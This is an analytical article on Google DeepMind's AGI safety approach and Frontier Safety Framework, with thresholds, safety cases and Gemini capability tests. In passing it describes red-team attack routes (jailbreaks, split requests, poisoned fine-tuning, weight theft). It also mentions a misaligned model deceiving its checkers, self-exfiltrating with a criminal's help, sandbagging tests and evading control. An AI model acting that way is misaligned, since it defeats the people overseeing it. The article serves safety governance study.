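# How Google DeepMind's AGI safety approach guards against misuse

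## Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. In April 2025 it published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how it plans to build much more capable systems without causing a catastrophe. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, and they present their approach as a research roadmap with many problems still open.

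Google DeepMind's approach covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. The permanent destruction of humanity qualifies, while a fatal self-driving car crash does not, because fatal crashes happen all the time. The company leaves it to society to judge the cases in between. With most technologies, a company can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear, but nobody can do that with an engineered pandemic. Google DeepMind therefore has to act on evidence of what a model could do for an attacker, before any attacker has used it that way.

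### What counts as misuse

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a person intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. Their example is a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Using a system includes asking it for something, modifying it, or deploying it, so the definition covers a thief who copies a model and retrains it to help with weapons as well as a customer who types a malicious question. It does not cover a developer that intentionally uses its own model to cause harm.

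Google DeepMind distinguishes misuse from three other sources of harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that convince human checkers even though it has information showing that the answers are wrong. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it had no record that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

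Google DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment because they call for different defences: the adversary is a human in misuse and the model itself in misalignment. Real cases can involve both. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself, and Google DeepMind would then apply both sets of defences.

Societies mostly prevent catastrophic attacks through policing, which stops some of them, and the threat of prison, which deters most people from trying. Shah and colleagues describe several ways AI could weaken these protections. It could give one person weapons expertise and a large, tireless workforce, removing the need for accomplices. It could help attackers evade surveillance, although it may also help the people watching them. It could also change faster than laws and institutions adapt. The main worries are cyberattacks, biological weapons,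 mass political persuasion and AI research itself, since a model that speeds up AI development would bring every other danger sooner. Shah and colleagues are less concerned about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than biological ones, because pathogens spread on their own and are hard to defend against, and the barrier to entry is fairly low.

### Weights, APIs and training

A model such as Gemini consists of its weights, which are a huge collection of numbers, and a program that uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. All of the model's abilities are stored in the weights. Developers first set the weights in pre-training, where the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing and picks up most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. In post-training, a shorter phase, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions, answers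 helpfully and declines certain requests. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Much of post-training is fine-tuning by the developer, but anyone with the right access can fine-tune a model for any purpose.

Most customers use the model without access to its weights, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can inspect it, block it or close the account. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a private version of the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's machines.

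Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private hardware, with no gateway or filter, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Such fine-tuning takes little effort. Shah and colleagues cite research in which even harmless-looking training data removed a model's safeguards. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's announcement of the paper (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), likewise gives the bypassing of guardrails as the reason to keep raw weights away from malicious actors. Every safeguard at the gateway therefore depends on the security of the weights.

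### Why the safeguards wait for the capability

Google DeepMind's strategy is based on the argument that a model can contribute to severe harm only if it can significantly help an attacker beyond the tools the attacker already has. Because strong safeguards are expensive, the developer should test each model for dangerous abilities and add those safeguards when the tests find one.

Safeguards against misuse cost money and can make a model less useful. A filter that catches more attackers also blocks more innocent questions and slows down answers. Deleting a model's knowledge of virology would make it useless to legitimate virologists. Keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs makes it harder for engineers to train and debug it. Shah and colleagues point out that a model could easily be made perfectly harmless by having it refuse every request, but nobody would want that model.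 They also think AGI would bring very large benefits, for instance in medicine and science, and they ask developers to carefully weigh the advantages and disadvantages of any safeguard that would limit those benefits.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the written rules that put the strategy into practice, says that models below the threshold also get safeguards. Only the heightened and costly safeguards are reserved for models that reach the threshold and could pose a severe risk.

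To decide when safeguards are needed, researchers start with threat modelling, working out who might attack, by what route, and which steps a model could make easier. From this they derive a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly raise an attacker's chances of success. Google calls this a Critical Capability Level and sets an alert threshold slightly below it to give early warning. Researchers then build tests that approximate the dangerous steps and forecast when a model will pass them, so that the safeguards are ready in time.

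The logic seems sound as far as it goes, but it rests on a few premises that could fail.

The strategy relies on tests detecting a dangerous ability if a model has it. A model's score depends heavily on how hard testers try to draw out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised results on a test of cyberattack skills by up to twenty times, using methods such as giving the model software tools and having it reason step by step. If outsiders find such a method after release, a model that tested below a capability threshold could exceed it with no change to its weights. Shah and colleagues leave open how much elicitation is enough. Their rough standard is to match the effort of a motivated attacker, and they think doing more is probably a poor use of resources.

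The strategy also assumes that a model's abilities will not jump past a threshold between one test and the next. Google DeepMind searched the literature for tasks on which models went from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single step of scaling, and found only a few. The two it describes each involved at least a roughly tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. This is decent evidence that progress is gradual relative to effort and computing power. It is weaker evidence that progress will be gradual over time, because Google DeepMind also thinks that AI could start to automate AI research, in which case several such steps might fit into a short period. To address this, it plans to leave a safety margin below each threshold and to have AI do more of the safety work as well.

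The strategy also assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in the large models of a few central developers. If someone could assemble a dangerous system from components that are each easy to reproduce, guarding any one component would achieve nothing, because an attacker could rebuild it without the guard. Even if these abilities are confined to a few developers' models, an attacker who meets strong safeguards at one company can go to another with weaker ones. Google DeepMind acknowledges in both the paper and the framework that the protection works for society only if all the relevant developers provide it.

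### From training to deployment

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* describes the paper's diagram of safeguards, which runs from a training stage to a deployment stage, with tests for dangerous capabilities in between.

Two of the safeguards change the model itself during training. Refusal training, part of post-training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and it must withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around those refusals. Capability suppression goes further and aims to remove the model's ability to help with such requests at all, though Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers have not yet managed to remove a capability completely.

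The next step is dangerous capability evaluations, which determine whether the costly safeguards are necessary. The diagram's left-to-right order can be slightly misleading here, because Shah and colleagues want testers to work on versions of the model whose abilities the safeguards do not mask. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens whatever it knows, and someone who stole the model could undo the refusals.

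At deployment, Google DeepMind adds safeguards around the model. It monitors for users trying to reach a dangerous capability, using automatic classifiers, signals from inside the model or human reviewers. When it finds one, it blocks the answer, softens it or passes the user to a weaker model. Vetted access limits dangerous capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, much as banks must verify their customers' identities. The company also secures the model's weights against theft by outsiders and insiders, because theft would make the other safeguards irrelevant. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, checks whether these safeguards are sufficient.

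Under the heading of societal readiness, Google DeepMind also proposes using AI to strengthen likely targets, for example by patching flaws in power companies' software before anybody exploits them. This measure works even when an attacker gets hold of a capable model.

Google DeepMind uses several layers of defence because each one can fail. Shah and colleagues expect detection methods to fail on somewhat different attacks, so one may catch a request that another misses. Other companies use the same principle, which engineers call defence in depth. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers are adopting it across training, deployment and later monitoring. But if a single disguise gets past both the model and its monitors, five layers may protect little better than one. Shah and colleagues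 acknowledge that, when their paper came out, research had not yet measured the benefit of combining some of the leading techniques.

### Two kinds of safety case

Google DeepMind wants a safety case before it releases a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The term comes from older engineering fields, and Shah and colleagues take their definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. They describe two kinds of safety case for misuse.

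An inability case is an argument that the model cannot do the harmful thing, so it hardly matters who uses it or how. The evidence is that the model fails the dangerous capability evaluations. These include multiple-choice questions, expert-graded written answers, practical tasks that the model carries out with software tools, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. All of these measure the danger indirectly. For example, testers cannot ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a chatbot's advice, so they check whether the model can help an amateur pass an exam on making a pathogen, and infer the risk from that. The thresholds are also vague. To test whether a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur, someone must first decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

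In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has a dangerous ability and argues that the safeguards keep attackers from using it. The evidence comes from red teaming. The testers pick an assumption on which the written argument depends, such as that the classifiers detect when a user asks about the formulation of a biological weapon, and try to show that it is false. They may attack through the ordinary API, with jailbreaks or by splitting one harmful request into many that look innocent; through a fine-tuning API, with poisoned training data; or around the APIs, by trying to steal the weights. Since a real attacker may put in much more effort than an employee with limited time, Google DeepMind would give the red team an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately loosened settings, and keep it separate from the people who built them. If an attack succeeds,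 the developer has to repair the safeguard or show that the case holds without that assumption.

People try to misuse the model with its safeguards off to measure its capabilities, and with them on to measure how well the safeguards work.

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer must show that the safeguards against misuse hold. Below the threshold, the developer can justify release by the model's poor test scores. If a model cannot find its way through a company's network, for example, a jailbreak that gets it to try is embarrassing but brings severe harm no closer. If the next version can, every jailbreak matters, and the scores become a reason for worry. Under Google's framework, the company treats the risk from a model that reaches no threshold as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities that a severe attack requires. If a model reaches a critical threshold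 for misuse, the company normally cannot release it externally until the responsible internal body has reviewed a safety case and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

A control case is much harder to make than an inability case. An inability case still holds if the weights are stolen, provided the evaluators tried about as hard as the thief would to draw out dangerous capabilities. Theft invalidates a control case because most of the safeguards stay on the company's servers and the thief can train away the rest. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to access a dangerous capability, but researchers do not yet have a good way to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk. Early control cases will therefore rely heavily on qualitative judgement.

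*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) treated misuse as mostly a future problem, because early evidence suggested that existing frontier models were not capable enough to add meaningfully to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. Eighteen months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered both assessments of the model's capabilities and separate tests of how well its safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse withstand attack.

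## The Frontier Safety Framework: the rule that decides when safeguards are required

Google published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, almost a year before the paper by Shah and colleagues. The company uses it to decide when a model is capable enough to need the costly safeguards. It applies to frontier models, meaning those whose general abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models.

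The current edition of the framework is version 3.1, from April 2026, the latest of four versions listed on Google DeepMind's website. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in late September that it was still the newest there. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* show that in October Google assessed the model against a type of threshold introduced in version 3.1.

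### From a threat model to a threshold

Google derives each Critical Capability Level (CCL) from a threat model and defines it as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause the severe harm in question.

For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the help a model adds to what people could do without any generative AI, which is the baseline Google uses.

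The definition names these attackers because Google expects them to gain the most. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, whereas a small group may have nobody who can grow a pathogen. The reference scenarios describe the routes such a group might take, but Google does not set out these scenarios in the framework. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so a model can increase expected harm by making an attack more likely to succeed or more destructive.

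An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a minimal capability. Suppose a biological attack takes four steps, and a small group without AI has a 90% chance of obtaining the materials, then a 10% chance of producing the pathogen, a 20% chance of making it usable as a weapon and a 90% chance of releasing it. The group's overall chance of success is the product of these, about 1.6%. A model that made the first step certain would raise this only to 1.8%, but one that raised the second step from 10% to 50% would raise it to 8.1%, five times the original figure. If a successful attack killed 10,000 people, the second model would increase the expected deaths from one attempt from 162 to 810. The capability to watch for is therefore help with producing the pathogen, and a model that could help only with obtaining materials is of much less concern.

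Google's framework gives no figure for how large an increase should count, and its definitions have become less specific over time. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached the CBRN level if it could significantly help a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, leading to a substantial increase in the ability to cause a "mass casualty event". Version 3.1 widens the threshold to include attackers with medium resources, but it replaces mass casualties with harm at "severe scale". Version 2.0 also set the cyber threshold at cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024, while version 3.1 gives no number.

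In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The change has some merit, because thresholds are meant to prevent harm, and a tenfold saving for attackers may not lead to much harm. But testers can at least try to measure a tenfold saving in an experiment. To estimate additional expected harm, they also need to know how many people would attempt an attack and how well the targets could defend themselves, which they can't learn by testing a model.

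### The misuse thresholds in version 3.1

Version 3.1 contains three CCLs for misuse. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL concerns misuse.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
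| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Gives the same actors uplift in reference scenarios | Material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Gives sufficient uplift with high-impact cyberattacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

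Google's other two CCLs and its other TCL cover models that could speed up or automate AI research, or evade human control.

Google added the manipulation level in version 3.0 and still calls it exploratory, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Flynn and colleagues say the TCLs are meant to help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

A TCL and an alert threshold both lie below a CCL, but the alert threshold is only a warning. When a model crosses it, Google examines how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which may include new safeguards. A TCL marks a danger in its own right, so a model that reaches the CBRN TCL needs safeguards and a review before release even if it is still far from the CCL.

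Version 3.1 has no TCL for cyberattacks, which leaves a gap that version 2.0 did not have. Under version 2.0, a model reached a CCL if it could drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on organisations with limited security, for example by automating them. Google reasoned that individuals with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but that automation would make them much cheaper. Under version 3.1, a model with this ability reaches a threshold only if the extra harm is severe. A long run of automated attacks on small hospitals or town councils might add up to severe harm, but if Google judged that it did not, the framework would require no additional safeguards. Google says it may add TCLs for more risks.

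### From the first assessment to release

Google starts by identifying risks. It considers a wide range of possible harms, selects the areas where significant or severe harms seem most likely, and writes scenarios and thresholds for each area.

Google then estimates a model's inherent risk, the risk it would pose without safeguards. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google carries out a critical capability assessment. This consists mainly of early warning evaluations, in which testers give the model suitable tools and computing power and measure how close it comes to each threshold. Google also considers other evidence, such as expert opinion, outside evaluations and findings from its monitoring of models after release.

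When Google updates a model, it first checks whether the model's abilities have changed materially before deciding whether to repeat the full assessment. It looks at features such as the model's size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google repeats the full assessment if the update has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk. This saves a lot of work when updates are frequent, but it could miss an update that improves at something dangerous while its general scores hardly change. Google may run shortened versions of the early warning evaluations to catch such cases, but the framework does not require this.

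If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google develops safeguards and tests them, revising them as needed. It uses the results in a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the danger that remains. The assessors can consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models already offer. Google must add a safety case if the model has reached a CCL, but not if it has reached only a TCL.

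The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, Google must judge that the deployment safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the weights are secure enough against theft. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection of the weights if that protection matches what others apply to similar models.

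These comparisons seem inconsistent with how the thresholds are defined. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a CCL regardless of how many rival models already have. But when Google decides whether to release the model, those rivals can become a reason to accept the risk. The argument for this is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if several companies reason this way, each can use the others' releases to justify its own, and they all end up following the standard of the least careful developer.

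Google's "appropriate governance function" approves releases, but the framework does not identify this body or its members. The body also reviews material changes to a safety case after release. It can let a small group of trusted testers use a model without a critical capability assessment if it considers the risk of that limited release acceptable.

The misuse rules do not require deployment safeguards for use inside Google. The company thinks its background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model in these ways.

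Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before general availability, meaning a public release without significant restrictions on users. Version 3.1 requires approval for external releases more broadly, so a restricted release to business customers would normally need it too. However, version 2.0 also provided for putting deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.1 still blocks external release without approval, but it no longer provides for pausing development.

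### How early the alarm must sound

An alert threshold must be far enough below the CCL to give Google time to act. The distance needed depends on how fast models improve, how often Google tests them and how long the safeguards take to build. When it launched the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described research towards an "early warning system", including ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

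None of the numbers in this illustrative example come from Google. Suppose a set of tests scores models from 0 to 100, and experts place the CCL at 80. The score of Google's best model rises by 2 points a month. Google tests it every three months and needs four months to build the safeguards.

The worst case is a model that scores just below the alert threshold, because nobody will test it again for three months. By then its score has risen by 6 points. The alarm goes off and engineers begin work on the safeguards, but the score rises by another 8 points before they finish. The alert threshold therefore has to be at least 14 points below the CCL, at 66:

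margin = monthly growth × (months between tests + months to build safeguards) = 2 × (3 + 4) = 14

Suppose growth doubles to 4 points a month and Google leaves the alert threshold at 66. A model that scores just under 66 in January will score about 78 in April, which triggers the alert. It will pass the CCL two weeks later. The safeguards won't be ready until August, three and a half months after that, when the model will score about 94. To have them ready in time at this growth rate, Google would need a margin of 28 points, which means an alert threshold of 52.

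More frequent testing would not solve this problem on its own. Even with daily tests, the score would rise by 16 points during the four months it takes to build the safeguards, and the old threshold leaves room for only 14. Google would have to lower the threshold or build the safeguards faster, perhaps by starting before any alarm. The threshold must also allow for errors in the tests. If testers failed to draw out the last 5 points of a model's ability, it would need to be another 5 points lower.

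Google designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a CCL before the next critical capability assessment. In the original example, that allows only for the 6 points of growth between tests. With an alert threshold of 74, the model could be about to reach the CCL when the alarm first went off, and the engineers would not have started on the safeguards. Google must approve the safeguards before an external release, so a late alarm should mostly just delay the launch. But a thief could steal the weights as soon as Google has trained the model, so strong security has to be in place earlier than the other safeguards.

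In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

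The advantage of this rule is that faster progress automatically brings the next test forward. If 6 points of growth in the example always took the same increase in effective compute, Google would test every six weeks after growth doubled, and the model would still gain only 6 points between tests. The model would gain another 16 points during the four months of building, so the margin would need to be 22 points instead of 28. Version 3.1 sets no fixed interval in either time or effective compute. Google can test more often or change the alert thresholds if progress makes the safety buffer too small, but it does not publish the growth rate or building time it assumes, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for real models.

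Version 3.1 also lets Google update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This makes sense if a test has turned out to be too easy. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 instead suggested adding more capability assessments in the same situation. Moving the threshold takes less work, and it removes the warning unless other tests take its place.

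### Who decides what is severe

Google accepts that the rule depends on judgement, because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and Google's assessments will often be partly subjective. It considers proportionality central to these assessments, meaning that a safeguard should match the expected impact of the risk and that Google should balance safety against innovation.

Google applies this reasoning differently to each kind of misuse. It worries about stolen models with CBRN abilities because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from cyberattacks, and it thinks manipulation would do harm more slowly, giving society time to respond. It therefore argues against the most expensive security for cyber and manipulation. It recommends Security Level 2+, an intermediate standard, for all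 three CCLs.

This is a reasonable way to spend a limited safety budget, because a company that treated every risk as a possible pandemic could release few products. But whether the safeguards are adequate then depends partly on judgements about society. If hospitals and power companies adopt automated defences more slowly than Google expects, the cyber safeguards will be too weak even if the tests measured the model's abilities perfectly.

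Outside comment on version 3.1 has been mixed. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a personal view that the new version is an improvement overall. The reviewer particularly likes the TCLs because they require Google to start managing a risk before it becomes severe, and thinks other frontier companies should consider something similar.

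But the reviewer also points out that the CBRN TCL and CCL are nearly identical apart from the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain how to tell these apart in practice. If Google decides that a model could contribute only to significant harm, it needs a residual risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. If it decides that the harm could be severe, it also needs a safety case. Google therefore decides how strong its own argument for releasing a model has to be.

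Clearer definitions and a clear division of authority would both help with this. In one short paragraph on its governance structure, Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, and assigns responsibilities to "all levels of the organization". The GovAI reviewer finds this thin because it leaves out who makes which decision, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may have detailed internal rules on all of these points, but outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve a release are independent of the people who want to launch it.

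The framework also does not guarantee an outside check. Google may involve external experts "as needed", but the reviewer notes that it does not specify when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has committed to seeking external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google aims to inform the relevant government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This too depends on Google's own assessment, and would not apply if Google concluded that its safeguards had dealt with the risk.

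In August 2026, Google decided to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team runs the CBRN tests on Google's models, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which credits the story to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some employees also feared that the team would be less able to identify risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

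Google explained that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice-president who leads the team and co-wrote the announcement of version 3.0, said that the team's work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind. If she is right, the tests may be as good as before. But an evaluator whose division also lobbies for the company has a conflict of interest when a test result threatens a launch, and version 3.1 has no rule protecting the testers' access or independence.

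## Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1: measuring dangerous capabilities

Between March 2025 and February 2026, Google released four models that reached an alert threshold for misuse: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google eventually concluded from a few kinds of test that none of them had reached a CCL. These tests all measure something easier to observe than the harm itself.

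### Four kinds of test

Multiple-choice exams are the easiest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, covers problems in laboratory work with viruses, and LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Google asks each question many times and shuffles the options, because a model's answers vary from run to run and it may favour an option for its position. A low score is fairly good news, since an attacker would need this sort of knowledge, but a high score is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A model may recognise the right answer in a list and still be unable to write a usable procedure.

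Open questions test for that. The model writes a full answer, and specialists judge whether it is accurate, complete and detailed enough to act on. But the specialists know much more than the attacker who would use the answer. Outside testers found that Deep Think occasionally made errors that only an expert would notice, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). An expert could easily correct an error that might set a novice back by months. Fixed questions can also understate the danger, because a real attacker would keep asking until the answer made sense. Google therefore has experts work through attack scenarios stage by stage and compare what they get from the model with what they can find on the web. It calls this red teaming, although here the experts are testing the model's knowledge rather than its safeguards.

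For cyberattacks, Google relies mainly on agent tasks, in which the model acts by itself with software tools. Most are capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. This makes it easy to tell whether the model succeeded. But a model that can't finish an attack alone may still greatly help a person who can do the missing part, and counting captured flags doesn't measure that help.

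In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Shah and colleagues consider these trials most useful when other tests do not reveal how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker. Biology is a good example because much laboratory skill is tacit and people learn it by doing. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory to see how much several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices in a biological threat scenario. Such trials are slow. When Google had to decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro, it had only preliminary results from this trial, and they concerned the previous generation of Gemini. Google counted them as evidence that the newer model was safe to release but did not publish the figures.

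### How hard to push the model

Elicitation means trying to find the score that a motivated attacker could reach by fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts or letting it compute for longer. Testers should start with the safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Shah and colleagues add that active elicitation also guards against models that someone has adjusted to fail the tests while keeping the ability. Google tested Deep Think without the extra safeguards that it later released with the model, but did not say whether the tested version still had ordinary refusal training. It also did not say whether the safeguards were off when it tested Gemini 3 Pro.

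Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough, because there is always something else to try. The 2025 paper's rough standard is to match the effort of a motivated attacker, which requires testers to guess how many people will attack the model after release, how skilled they will be and how long they will keep trying. A team with a few weeks may achieve less than thousands of users over a year. But a score that only a large team of AI researchers could reach would be weak evidence of what a small group could do, and acting on it would bring in burdensome safeguards too soon.

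Even the number of attempts can change a result a great deal. Google counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model captures the flag at least once in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the challenge is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model solves a hard challenge on 2% of attempts (an invented figure), its chance of solving it at least once rises from 18% with 10 attempts to 64% with 50 and 87% with 100, even though its ability stays the same.

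In the tests behind its November 2025 report, Google DeepMind gave the Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro 75. Gemini 3 Pro also got more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search. Google acknowledges that these changes mean the results can't be compared directly, and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the tests the same. That seems the right priority for a release decision, but it makes the rate of progress harder to measure, and Google needs to know that rate to set an alert threshold far enough below the CCL. The methods Google lists for its cyber tests also don't include fine-tuning the model for hacking, which someone who stole the weights could do.

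### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report. In April, Fortune reported that this appeared to break promises the company had made to the US government and at international summits to publish such reports for major new models. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Later that month, it published a short model card, a document that describes a model's uses, limits and test results.

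Google addressed whether the tests had taken place, but the critics were also asking to see the results. When outsiders receive results weeks after a launch, they cannot point out a mistake until people are already using the model. The delay looks worse in hindsight because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold.

Google's main cyber test is its key skills benchmark, which covers reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. An outside company supplied the challenges, which are rated easy (college student level), medium (graduate student) or hard (experienced professional). Google later reported that the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. After the alert, Google deployed safeguards and began testing more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

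### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think sets off the CBRN alarm

Deep Think, released in August 2025, explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 34.8%, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind judged the differences between the models to be exceptional and ran its full set of evaluations.

Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every biology and chemistry exam. Its written answers were often more detailed, and some were precise enough that an attacker might be able to use them. However, it did not consistently help with all the bottlenecks in an attack. Google then had 15 experts, eight of its own and seven from outside, work through selected scenarios from the position of an attacker with few resources. The experts disagreed about how likely such an attack was to succeed without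 AI, but they estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the attack.

From this assessment and the model's general abilities, Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. It therefore launched the model with additional safeguards, including monitoring and the power to disable abusive accounts, after its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case.

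Google largely followed its written strategy here, adding safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. However, outsiders could not check the details, because Google kept the safety case internal and withheld the threat models to avoid helping attackers. Google's own tests also included no open-ended questions about chemical weapons. It left that subject to outside testers, who had only interim results at launch.

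On the key skills benchmark, Deep Think solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. On an older set of capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 73 of 76 easy ones, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that Deep Think remained at the cyber alert threshold but below the CCLs, because it still struggled with the challenges that most resemble real attacks.

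Google's figure of 6 hard challenges for the Gemini 2.5 models dates from November, three months after it reported 4 for Deep Think. Google did not explain the difference. Between the two reports, it doubled the number of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 100, which could account for some of the increase.

### Gemini 3 Pro: a better model and a quieter alarm

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench and about as well as they did on the virology test. Yet it did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached in August. In September, Google had introduced version 3.0 of its framework, which defined the CCL by additional expected harm instead of help towards a mass casualty event. Google DeepMind considers the new threshold better calibrated to real-world harm. It also said further analysis had shown that Deep Think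 did not reach the CCL.

The test results give this decision some support. Experts found Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally accurate but short on detail, with little that an attacker could not find on the web. Its nuclear answers were also mostly actionable, but again not new. The main benefit was time saved. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks likewise found that the model could save trained users time, but that people with less training got minimal help and were sometimes worse off. Those who examined radiological and nuclear risks rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and found the answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

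It is unclear why experts found substantial uplift in parts of an attack in August but minimal uplift in November. They may have examined different scenarios or applied a different standard. Google did not publish a comparison of the two models under a single definition, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the model rather than the definition. Time savings may also matter more than Google's conclusion implies, since a group that finishes each attempt sooner can make more attempts. The disagreement is less urgent because Google kept safeguards against CBRN misuse in place as a precaution.

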